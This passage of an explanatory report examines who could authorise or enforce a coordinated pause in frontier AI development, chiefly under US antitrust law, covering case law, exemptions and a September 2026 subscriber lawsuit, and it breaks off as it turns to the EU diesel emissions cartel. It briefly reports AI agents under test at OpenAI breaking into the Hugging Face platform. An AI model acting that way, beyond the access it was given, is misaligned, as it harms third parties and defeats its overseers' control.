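# Who Would Have Legal Authority Over a Coordinated Pause in Frontier AI Development

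## What a coordinated pause is and what authority over one would mean

A coordinated pause in frontier AI development is an arrangement in which several companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models stop or slow that work on shared conditions. "Frontier AI" covers both the models and their builders, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Any one of these companies can stop when it likes, but competitors may need legal permission to agree to stop together, and someone has to be able to check that they all keep the agreement. As of early December 2026, no legislature or treaty had created a body for this purpose. Competition authorities, export control offices, consumer protection agencies, securities regulators and the AI regulators of Europe and China each have powers relevant to some part of a pause.

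Here, "development" means training and improving a model inside a company, and "deployment" means giving other people access to it. A pause can cover either or both. In 2026, most advocates of a pause preferred the word "pacing", by which they meant slowing development without halting it.

### From a failed test to resumed work

In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett describe how a pause could begin and end. Developers, or someone they hire, test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon. The pause begins when a model fails. Its developer stops training it (fine-tuning included), keeps it off the market, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and publishes no related research. Other developers then learn of the failure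 and do the same with their own similar models. Meanwhile, the first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, and tries to make it safer or put controls around it. Work resumes once the model clears a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett think might sensibly be higher than the one that triggered the pause.

Unlike a general moratorium, this scheme triggers a pause only when a model fails the test, and it does so every time one fails. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be and which other models count as "similar", so whoever settles those questions decides which companies have to stop.

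The same steps can run under four kinds of arrangement, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Version | Who tests the models | How rivals learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers, a third party, or both | Published results | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| By agreement | An auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
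| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| By law | An auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett rank the voluntary version last, since a developer under commercial pressure can carry on regardless. A contract is firmer, with an arbitrator for disputes and penalties for breach. In many countries, though, it is hard to force a company to perform a contract, so a rich enough developer could pay the penalty and keep going. They think the shared auditor is the most promising compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. One organisation runs the same tests on every developer and shares the results, so rivals need not discuss their plans. They hope this would ease the antitrust problem, though they note that they are not antitrust experts. Eventually they want the law to require pausing, because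 only then would a democratically legitimate body take part in the decision. The drawbacks are delay and the risk that the industry captures its regulator. They also mention a quicker option, which is for an existing agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission to use powers it already has.

The argument was theoretical, and the authors say that no empirical evidence yet supported the benefits they expected. They also warned that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, a danger that a competition lawyer would recognise.

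### How the idea became a live question in 2026

Calls for a pause go back at least to an open letter of 2023. AI companies took up the idea in the summer of 2026, starting on 4 June with *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic's research institute. The institute described how much of Anthropic's development work the company's own models already did, and wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. A credible pause, it wrote, would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expected to join such a pause but did not offer to stop alone, which it thought would change the front-runner and accomplish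 little else.

Pacing the Frontier (2026), a joint statement published on 28 July by employees of competing companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not call for anyone to use those tools yet. Nolan (2026) reported the number of signatories a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their reasons for signing differed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily,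 before the government got involved.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two things had convinced him. AI was speeding up the building of the next generation of AI, and in July agents under test at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. His plan has three steps:

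1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators standing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei conceded that parts of the second were "legally challenging". According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he wanted the US government to issue an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss limits without breaking the law against agreements that restrain competition.

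Two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, agreed the same day. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Altman promised evaluators the same access. A day later, he wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting (*Should frontier AI development slow down?*, The Indian Express). Acting alone, OpenAI had already stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks.

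Governments were less receptive. President Trump told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he posted that the United States already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). It is unclear which powers he meant; Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, was more favorable, calling Amodei's moves "pretty sensible" in The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*.

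The proposal also met hostility from China, though the report is second-hand. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes to President Xi Jinping the remark that the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook". He also quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance.

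The most legally relevant reply came from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, who told the companies to slow down if their models frightened them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right about a company acting alone, as OpenAI's two weeks had shown. But Amodei wanted clearance for an agreement among competitors, which is a different act.

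Other critics objected to the companies being in charge at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, predicted a cartel of incumbents. But the article also quotes a passage from the September essay in which Amodei says that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective method of pacing because it also covers unwilling companies.

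In his sequel of 30 November, Amodei called for a law that would let authorities block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic meanwhile moved the start of pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January 2027, but continued small-scale research. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

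### Four powers under one word

"Authority" over a pause may mean any of four powers, and a public body can easily hold one without the others.

The mildest form of authority is the power to allow a private agreement, for example by granting an antitrust waiver. A waiver removes a legal risk for companies that want to pause together, but it does not require unwilling companies to join them.

A body with the power to stop a release can keep a model off the market or have it withdrawn, but the developer still has the model and can keep using it in-house. Amodei had already proposed such a body in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as an agency modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service.

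The power to stop training applies inside a company before any product exists. This is the power a pause in development most clearly needs if someone refuses to take part, and Amodei's November principles would create it.

Authority over a pause would also include the power to inspect. Anthropic's embedded evaluators were to have desks, badges and company computers, and to publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. These terms are generous, but Anthropic set them. Zvi reports that in practice developers have held back from giving full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Evaluators who come by invitation lack that security,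 and they can only report what they find unless someone else can act on it.

### How far a power reaches

Jurisdiction is a body's legal power over a subject, a person or company, and a territory. A body can act only when all three fall within its power. A competition authority can examine how an agreement between rivals affects competition, but it has no power to judge whether a model is too dangerous to train. A securities regulator deals with companies that raise money from investors, and an auditor appointed by contract has power only over those who signed. Territory is the hardest of the three to determine for AI, because a developer may have its headquarters in one country, rent computers in a second and have customers nearly everywhere. A state can generally give orders within its borders, and to some extent to its own companies abroad and to foreign companies that sell to its residents.

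This is why the distinction between development and deployment matters so much. A release is public and needs a market, so a state with many customers can set conditions even for a foreign developer. Training needs no customers and is easy to hide. Anthropic judged training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. A regulator with authority only over releases can keep a model from its own residents, but it cannot stop the developer from building the next one elsewhere.

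In 2023, a power over releases alone might have seemed tolerable. Alaga and Schuett wrote then that most risk scenarios required a model to be deployed. But Amodei's two reasons for slowing down in 2026 both concern what happens before release, so such a power would have come too late to address them. Models help build their successors inside the company, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal risks by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that roughly 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an internal research model.

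### A six-month halt by four companies

Suppose that three US companies and one Chinese company agree not to start any large training runs for six months. They define "large" by training compute, the number of floating-point operations used to train a model. Each company may keep selling its existing models and running small experiments. Because one company is Chinese, the agreement goes beyond the second step of Amodei's plan, which covers only democracies, and meets Anthropic's condition that a meaningful pause include more than one country.

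Before anyone signs, the lawyers will want to know whether competitors may legally make this agreement, who could assure them of that in advance, and whether an assurance from the US government would have any effect in the EU or China, or protect the companies if a customer sues. They will also ask whether the US companies may share technical test results with the Chinese one, and what each company must tell its investors. A fifth developer stays out and keeps training, which raises the question of whether any government could order it to stop or cut off its supply of chips.

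In the third month, a rumour spreads that one of the four has begun a large training run in a data centre it rents in another country. The others want the site inspected, and the inspector may need consent from the company, the host country, or both. Another party releases a model it finished training before the halt. The agreement permits this, but a regulator might still be able to prevent it. In the fifth month, the Chinese company announces that it has finished its safety work and intends to resume training. Someone then needs the authority to decide whether it may, and that decision has to be enforceable in China.

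## The September 2026 slowdown proposal under US antitrust law

Before agreeing to a six-month halt, the four companies in that example would have to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law on which US antitrust law is based. Section 1 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" between US states or with foreign countries, so adding a Chinese company would not by itself take the agreement outside the Act. Because almost any contract restrains somebody, the Supreme Court has long read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints.

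Violating the Sherman Act can bring criminal fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison terms of up to ten years for individuals. Customers who sue and win collect three times their losses, known as treble damages.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), published less than three months before Amodei's September essay, is the most detailed application of Section 1 to a pause. Felstead concluded that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against joining one. He is a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk and wants safety cooperation, so he has no motive to exaggerate the obstacle. A court would analyze the case in roughly the order below.

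### Whether there is an agreement

Section 1 applies only to joint conduct. OpenAI decided on its own to stop training GPT-6 Astra, so the decision did not violate Section 1, however much its customers lost from the delay.

Competitors can make an agreement without writing it down or meeting. They need only reach an understanding, which a court may infer from what they said and did. In a criminal case the agreement itself is the offence, so prosecutors need not show that anyone carried it out. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the Justice Department's manual on this point.

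Parallel behaviour alone is not enough to show an agreement, though. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company might have had its own reasons for staying out, and the customers had alleged nothing that plausibly suggested an agreement. AI companies may therefore watch one another and slow down separately, even if each hopes the rest will follow.

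The developers may also lobby together. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 railroad case, competitors do not break the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would restrain competition. Amodei, Altman and Musk can all call for a statute that slows every frontier developer, but they run an antitrust risk if they agree to slow down before it is enacted.

### Whether it restricts output

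Felstead defines an output restriction broadly, as an agreement between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of a product. The companies in the example could object that training comes before there is anything to sell, and that they would keep selling all their current models during the halt.

The Justice Department has challenged agreements at the research stage before. In 1969 it sued the four large US carmakers and their trade association for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial, so no court ruled on the theory. The case still makes it hard to argue that research comes too early in product development for antitrust law to apply.

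According to Holland & Knight, companies might agree under Amodei's second step to limit the amount of training compute, the way they structure training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Each limit would slow the arrival of better models, as intended. The firm advises that a court would view a promise to slow capability development together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

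### Which test applies

A court then picks one of two tests, and the choice may decide the case.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain types of agreement between competitors without hearing evidence about their reasons or any good the agreement did. The plaintiff must still prove that the competitors made the agreement. These types include price fixing, market division and naked output restrictions, which are limits on output that serve no wider joint project.

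Courts decide most antitrust cases under the rule of reason, weighing the effects of the agreement. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit. Courts sometimes use a shortened version, called a "quick look", when the harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

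In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the defendant escaped the per se rule but still lost. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, had limited the number of football games on television and stopped universities from selling the television rights to their own games. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits among competitors outright, but it made an exception because a sports league cannot exist unless rival teams agree on some rules. It then applied the rule of reason and struck down the television plan.

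The league exception would be hard for AI companies to use, since frontier models plainly can reach the market without an agreement to hold them back. The companies would have a better argument on another ground that Felstead identifies in the same judgment. Courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar types of arrangement, and a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test would be new to any judge.

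*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is factually closer to a pause, and worse for the companies. Lawyers whom Washington, DC, paid to defend poor people agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. Many people sympathised, and the city gave in within about two weeks. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. It compared the per se rules to speed limits and bans on stunt flying over crowded areas, which the state may enforce without proving that a particular driver or pilot would have hurt someone.

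The trial lawyers also argued that they were only seeking legislation. The Court answered that they had withheld their services to get it, which *Noerr* does not protect. The same answer would apply to AI companies that stopped work together until Congress passed a safety law. However, the trial lawyers wanted higher pay, while companies that pause would give up revenue, at least at first. That difference might make a judge more willing to look at the whole arrangement, though a shortage of new models could also let the companies charge more for the old ones.

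### Whether safety can be a defence

If a court does apply the rule of reason, the companies would argue that unchecked competition is dangerous. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to that defence.

The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, shoddy engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court replied that the policy of the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". It also said that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if badly made, and that courts could not protect the public by granting the manufacturers monopoly privileges. Only Congress can decide that an industry is too dangerous for competition.

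Felstead considers whether a judge might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the possible harms of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from an AI company. Bridge collapses also harm people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is one of scale rather than kind, and the 1978 judgment contains no exception for large harms.

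This reading has support among specialists. For *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether competitors who slow their releases for safety need special protection. One replied that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. The expert also thought such weighing unwise, because it would invite other industries to make similar arguments for other social goals.

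### Applying the test to the four pause designs

Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing come out very differently. The assessments in this table follow Felstead.

| Version | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Position under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | No, if each company really decides for itself | Little risk |
| By agreement | Yes, in a written contract | Considerable risk of per se illegality |
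| Shared auditor | Each company signs only with the auditor, but one company's failed test stops the others | Uncertain, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| By law | No; each company obeys the law | No violation |

The shared auditor is the hard case under antitrust law because it resembles a structure courts call "hub and spoke". In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one at a time, to limit sales to discount warehouse clubs, and each maker agreed on the understanding that the others would too. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had in effect agreed with one another. AI companies that sign identical contracts with one auditor, each knowing about the others' contracts, would be in a similar position.

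Their best answer is that the auditor is independent and applies fixed tests, so no company chooses when a rival has to stop. Felstead thinks this could support an argument for the rule of reason. He also suggests studying whether the auditor could qualify as a standard-setting body. A US statute already applies the rule of reason to such bodies.

OpenAI's charter shows how a promise can move from one row of the table to another. The company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but assisting another company presumably requires that company's consent. Felstead argues that once the two work out terms, the clause might become an agreement to restrict output.

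Under any of the designs, a pause that companies can trust needs firm commitments, notice when a model fails, inspection and a penalty for cheating. The difficulty is that these features would also establish the existence and terms of an agreement, as Felstead points out. A stable price cartel needs ways to detect and punish cheating because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others. AI companies in a pause need them too, because each would gain by secretly training.

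Enforcers usually have to infer a cartel from evidence such as emails and hotel bills, but here they could read the contract. If the three other companies in the example demanded to inspect the rented data centre in the third month, that would be evidence that they thought they had a right to do so. The companies could lower their legal risk by dropping inspection and penalties, but that would leave them with only the voluntary version.

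### The argument that no exemption is needed

Many antitrust lawyers think the companies are worrying too much, partly because of the ancillary restraints doctrine, which dates from the 1890s. Under this doctrine, a restraint that would be illegal alone can be lawful if it is subordinate to, and reasonably necessary for, a genuine joint project.

In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), an appliance retailer and a seller of building materials put up a store building together, and each promised not to sell the other's main products there. On its own, such a promise divides a market, but the appeals court judged it under the rule of reason because neither company would have wanted to build next door to a direct competitor. The Justice Department and FTC took the same approach in guidelines issued in 2000. They said that if competitors combined their efforts in a way that raised efficiency,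 the agencies would apply the rule of reason to any restraint reasonably necessary for the benefits.

An AI pause could be structured this way. Several companies might run a joint laboratory that tests their models and pools engineers to repair dangerous ones. When a model failed, the companies would agree not to train or release models with the same flaw until the joint team had fixed it. The pause would be part of a real collaboration and would end when the flaw was fixed. A judge could also see why the pause is necessary, since a company that went ahead with the flawed design would have little reason to share what it knew about the flaw.

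The six-month halt in the example is not part of any such project. It applies to every large training run, whether or not a model has failed a test, and a plaintiff would argue that joint safety research could continue without it. A plaintiff could make the same argument against Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress, except to the extent that companies tie those limits to particular tests.

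A bolder argument is that an agreement that prevents an AI catastrophe increases output over time, because the catastrophe would destroy far more output than a pause delays. The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support, since OpenAI suspended training and slowed other work afterwards. The argument also avoids the engineers' mistake of calling competition harmful. Its premise is that customers will end up with more AI under a pause than without one, and antitrust courts do accept more output as a benefit.

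A court applying the per se rule would not hear this argument. Under the rule of reason, the judge would have to weigh a delay that is certain against a disaster of unknown probability, and decide how much the pause reduces that probability. The engineers could also have reworded their defence in this way, since collapsed buildings reduce output too. It is unclear how federal enforcers would weigh the argument. David Lawrence, policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in March 2026 that enforcers had acted too late in an earlier phase of the internet, according to MLex (2026). Speaking for himself, he urged attention to conduct that excludes rivals and weakens incentives to innovate. A pause that entrenched today's leading companies would fit that description, though a short one that prevented a serious accident might not.

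According to a report on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analyses, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division until the end of the Biden administration, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thought existing laws were sufficient to deal with dangerous products. Miller, a partner at the law firm Vinson & Elkins, wrote in September that companies had more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggested. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

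Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption, and the largest group wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse.

These views conflict with Felstead's less than they seem to. He too expects most forms of collaboration to survive a challenge, including joint testing, incident reports and shared evaluation models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Kanter was defending this kind of work, and he also said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. The Mondaq analysis makes the same distinction between sharing information about threats and flaws, which is comparatively safe, and agreeing on release dates, training investment or the pace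 of innovation, which comes close to what competitors may not decide together. The advice that no exemption is needed is therefore sound for safety work, but it offers little reassurance to companies that want to agree on a slowdown.

### Who decides

No US official can give the companies an approval that binds everyone who could bring an antitrust case against them. The Justice Department and the FTC share civil enforcement of federal antitrust law, but only the department can bring criminal cases under it. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' laws. Private plaintiffs can also sue under federal or state law, and they bring most antitrust cases.

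The two federal antitrust agencies differed in tone in September. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told an audience at Georgetown University that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express. He said the combination sounded like "moat-digging", in which regulation would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let incumbents cooperate. He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver.

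Two days later Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting and that none had asked for one. Woodward is the third-ranking official in the Justice Department and took direct charge of its Antitrust Division in June, as Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that the administration was considering updating its antitrust guidance on cybersecurity to cover threats from AI.

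In that guidance, issued in 2014, the two agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar AI guidance could cover sharing information about newly found ways to misuse a model, or defences against them. The agencies approved the exchange of threat data partly because companies were not sharing their plans for prices and output, so the AI guidance would not easily extend to an agreement about how fast to train models.

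The agencies also lack broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, having withdrawn their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*), so his suspicion of an exemption does not mean he opposes guidance. The agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and closed it to comments in May. They had issued no replacement by July, according to the newsletter aicentral (*The “Safety” Cartel*). The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, asked in its comment for more certainty about several kinds of AI collaboration, including joint standards and safety testing.

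Restoring the old text unchanged would help frontier developers very little. Its "safety zones", within which the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful, covered only groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, or research projects that faced at least three independent rivals. A pause among most of the leading developers would fail both conditions. Narrowing it to qualify would not help, because a pause that left three equally capable competitors running would achieve little.

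Any state could still bring an antitrust suit against an AI pause that the federal government had approved. By April 2026 the Justice Department had settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. A group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court is enough to deter a company's general counsel, even one who expects to win.

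Congress could bind all of these parties. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that a group of senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies earlier in 2026, in negotiations over the annual defence policy bill. No exemption had become law by early December. The companies' request appears to have broadened. Amodei asked in his essay for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

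Some of the opposition comes from legislators who want to regulate AI. "No to the antitrust exemption," Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing on 30 September. He also rejected any role for the companies in writing the rules and any further "colluding", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Hawley wanted to make developers pay for damage caused by agents they had designed recklessly, and to let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. Under his plan, each company would slow down on its own for fear of liability, and none would need permission to coordinate.

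### What each form of protection binds

Lawyers and commentators use "waiver", "safe harbour" and "exemption" loosely. The differences matter to a company deciding whether to sign, because each form of protection stops different people from suing.

A business review letter is the easiest to ask for. A company describes what it plans to do, and the Justice Department replies that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A federal court has confirmed that the first answer does not give the company immunity from later suits. According to the department's own rules, however, the department has never brought a criminal case against a company that received that answer after full disclosure. The letter does not bind states, customers or the FTC, which issues its own advisory opinions, but a judge in a private case may find it persuasive.

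By late 2025, no frontier developer appeared to have requested one for safety cooperation. Felstead suspects they feared the third answer, which would leave them more exposed than before. The procedure also covers only proposed conduct, so companies have to apply before they begin.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection and is already law. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason, under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, when competitors contract to carry out a joint research venture. If the competitors notify the Justice Department and FTC, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages, not treble damages. Joint safety tests and shared benchmarks would probably qualify.

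The Act probably would not cover a pause. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a party's products. It also excludes most restrictions on a party's research outside the venture, and a halt to training is such a restriction. Felstead proposes an amendment that would cover output limits tied to a specific safety risk if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

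Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, is less familiar and fits a pause better. It allows the president to consult industry and arrange "voluntary agreements" that help provide for the national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including those under similar state laws. In 2020 the government used the section to let medical suppliers coordinate the supply of scarce equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic.

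Before companies can use the section, the president must find a threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes, and the attorney general must then find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Officials supervise the drafting, and each agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. A slowdown would be unusual, since governments have mostly used the section to increase the supply of something. An administration could argue that a pause protects critical infrastructure from AI agents. But companies cannot start the process without the executive, and President Trump had just dismissed the case for slowing down.

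One kind of new statute would exempt an agreement from antitrust law and let companies decide whether to join it. Congress did this in 2015 for exchanges of information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI, covering the exchange of "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. That wording would protect a warning that a model had failed a test, but it is much less clear that it would protect a promise to stop training in response.

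The government could instead require the pause by statute. Companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring, so this would largely remove the antitrust problem. The statute would also cover the fifth developer, which never wanted to join. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

| Protection | Who grants it | Effect on federal enforcers | Effect on states and private plaintiffs | Use for a coordinated pause |
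|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Records the department's present intention | None, though a judge may find it persuasive | Available on request; the answer may be no |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Shape enforcement; the agencies can withdraw them | None, though a judge may find them persuasive | Depends on the text |
| Cooperative research act | Already law | Guarantees the rule of reason | Guarantees the rule of reason; can limit damages | Covers joint testing, probably not the pause |
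| Section 708 agreement | President, with the attorney general's finding | Gives companies a defence | Gives companies a defence | Possible, if the president wants it |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Bars federal cases | Bars federal claims, and state claims if Congress includes them | Possible, for willing companies |
| Statutory duty to pause | Congress | No violation to pursue | No violation to pursue | Complete, and covers unwilling companies in US jurisdiction |

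### The subscribers' lawsuit

Private plaintiffs acted before any public authority did. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Musk's SpaceX) in federal court in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent every paid subscriber in the country, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

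The plaintiffs argue that AI subscribers are paying partly for steady improvement, so each subscription is worth less if the main rivals agree that progress should be slower than competition would make it. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. That concession avoids a conflict with *Noerr*, which protects such requests.

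The plaintiffs also do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs object to who is deciding, arguing that the antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too ...", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument applies *Professional Engineers* to AI, and on that point the plaintiffs have the stronger precedent.

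The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement is weaker. It consists mainly of public statements on 12 September, in which Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs also trace the coordination to July's Pacing the Frontier statement, which refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But employees signed that statement, and their signatures do not show that their employers had promised one another anything.

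The companies can argue that they publicly approved of an idea without agreeing to carry it out. Nobody on 12 September named a date, a compute limit or a penalty. Anthropic committed only to something it could do alone, and Amodei wrote that stronger coordination would need government support, which suggests that he did not think he had a deal. The terms missing from the September exchange would have made a pause credible, but their absence is now the companies' best defense.

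Other facts help the plaintiffs. They could present Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as acceptance. If the case survives its first stage, they could demand emails and notes from Lehane's several weeks of talks with Anthropic and Google. They could also cite Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining of its next model as an actual delay, although Anthropic can answer that it made the decision independently.

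The subscribers would also have to prove that the alleged agreement cost them money. They would need to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without it and what the difference was worth to a monthly subscriber, at a time when all four companies were still releasing models.

As of early December 2026, press coverage had reported no steps after the filing, and the class was still only proposed. The companies' obvious first move is a motion to dismiss under *Twombly*, which would require the judge to decide whether one essay and three approving replies on the same day plausibly amount to an agreement.

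## The European car emissions cartel and competition authorities outside the United States

Defeating the subscribers in California would protect the AI companies only from US claims. They also sell in Europe, where the EU treaty expressly prohibits agreements between companies that limit "technical development". On 8 July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for such an agreement. The decision is the closest precedent for rivals agreeing to hold back a technology.

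### What the carmakers agreed

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car that removes more of the gases uses more AdBlue, so it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

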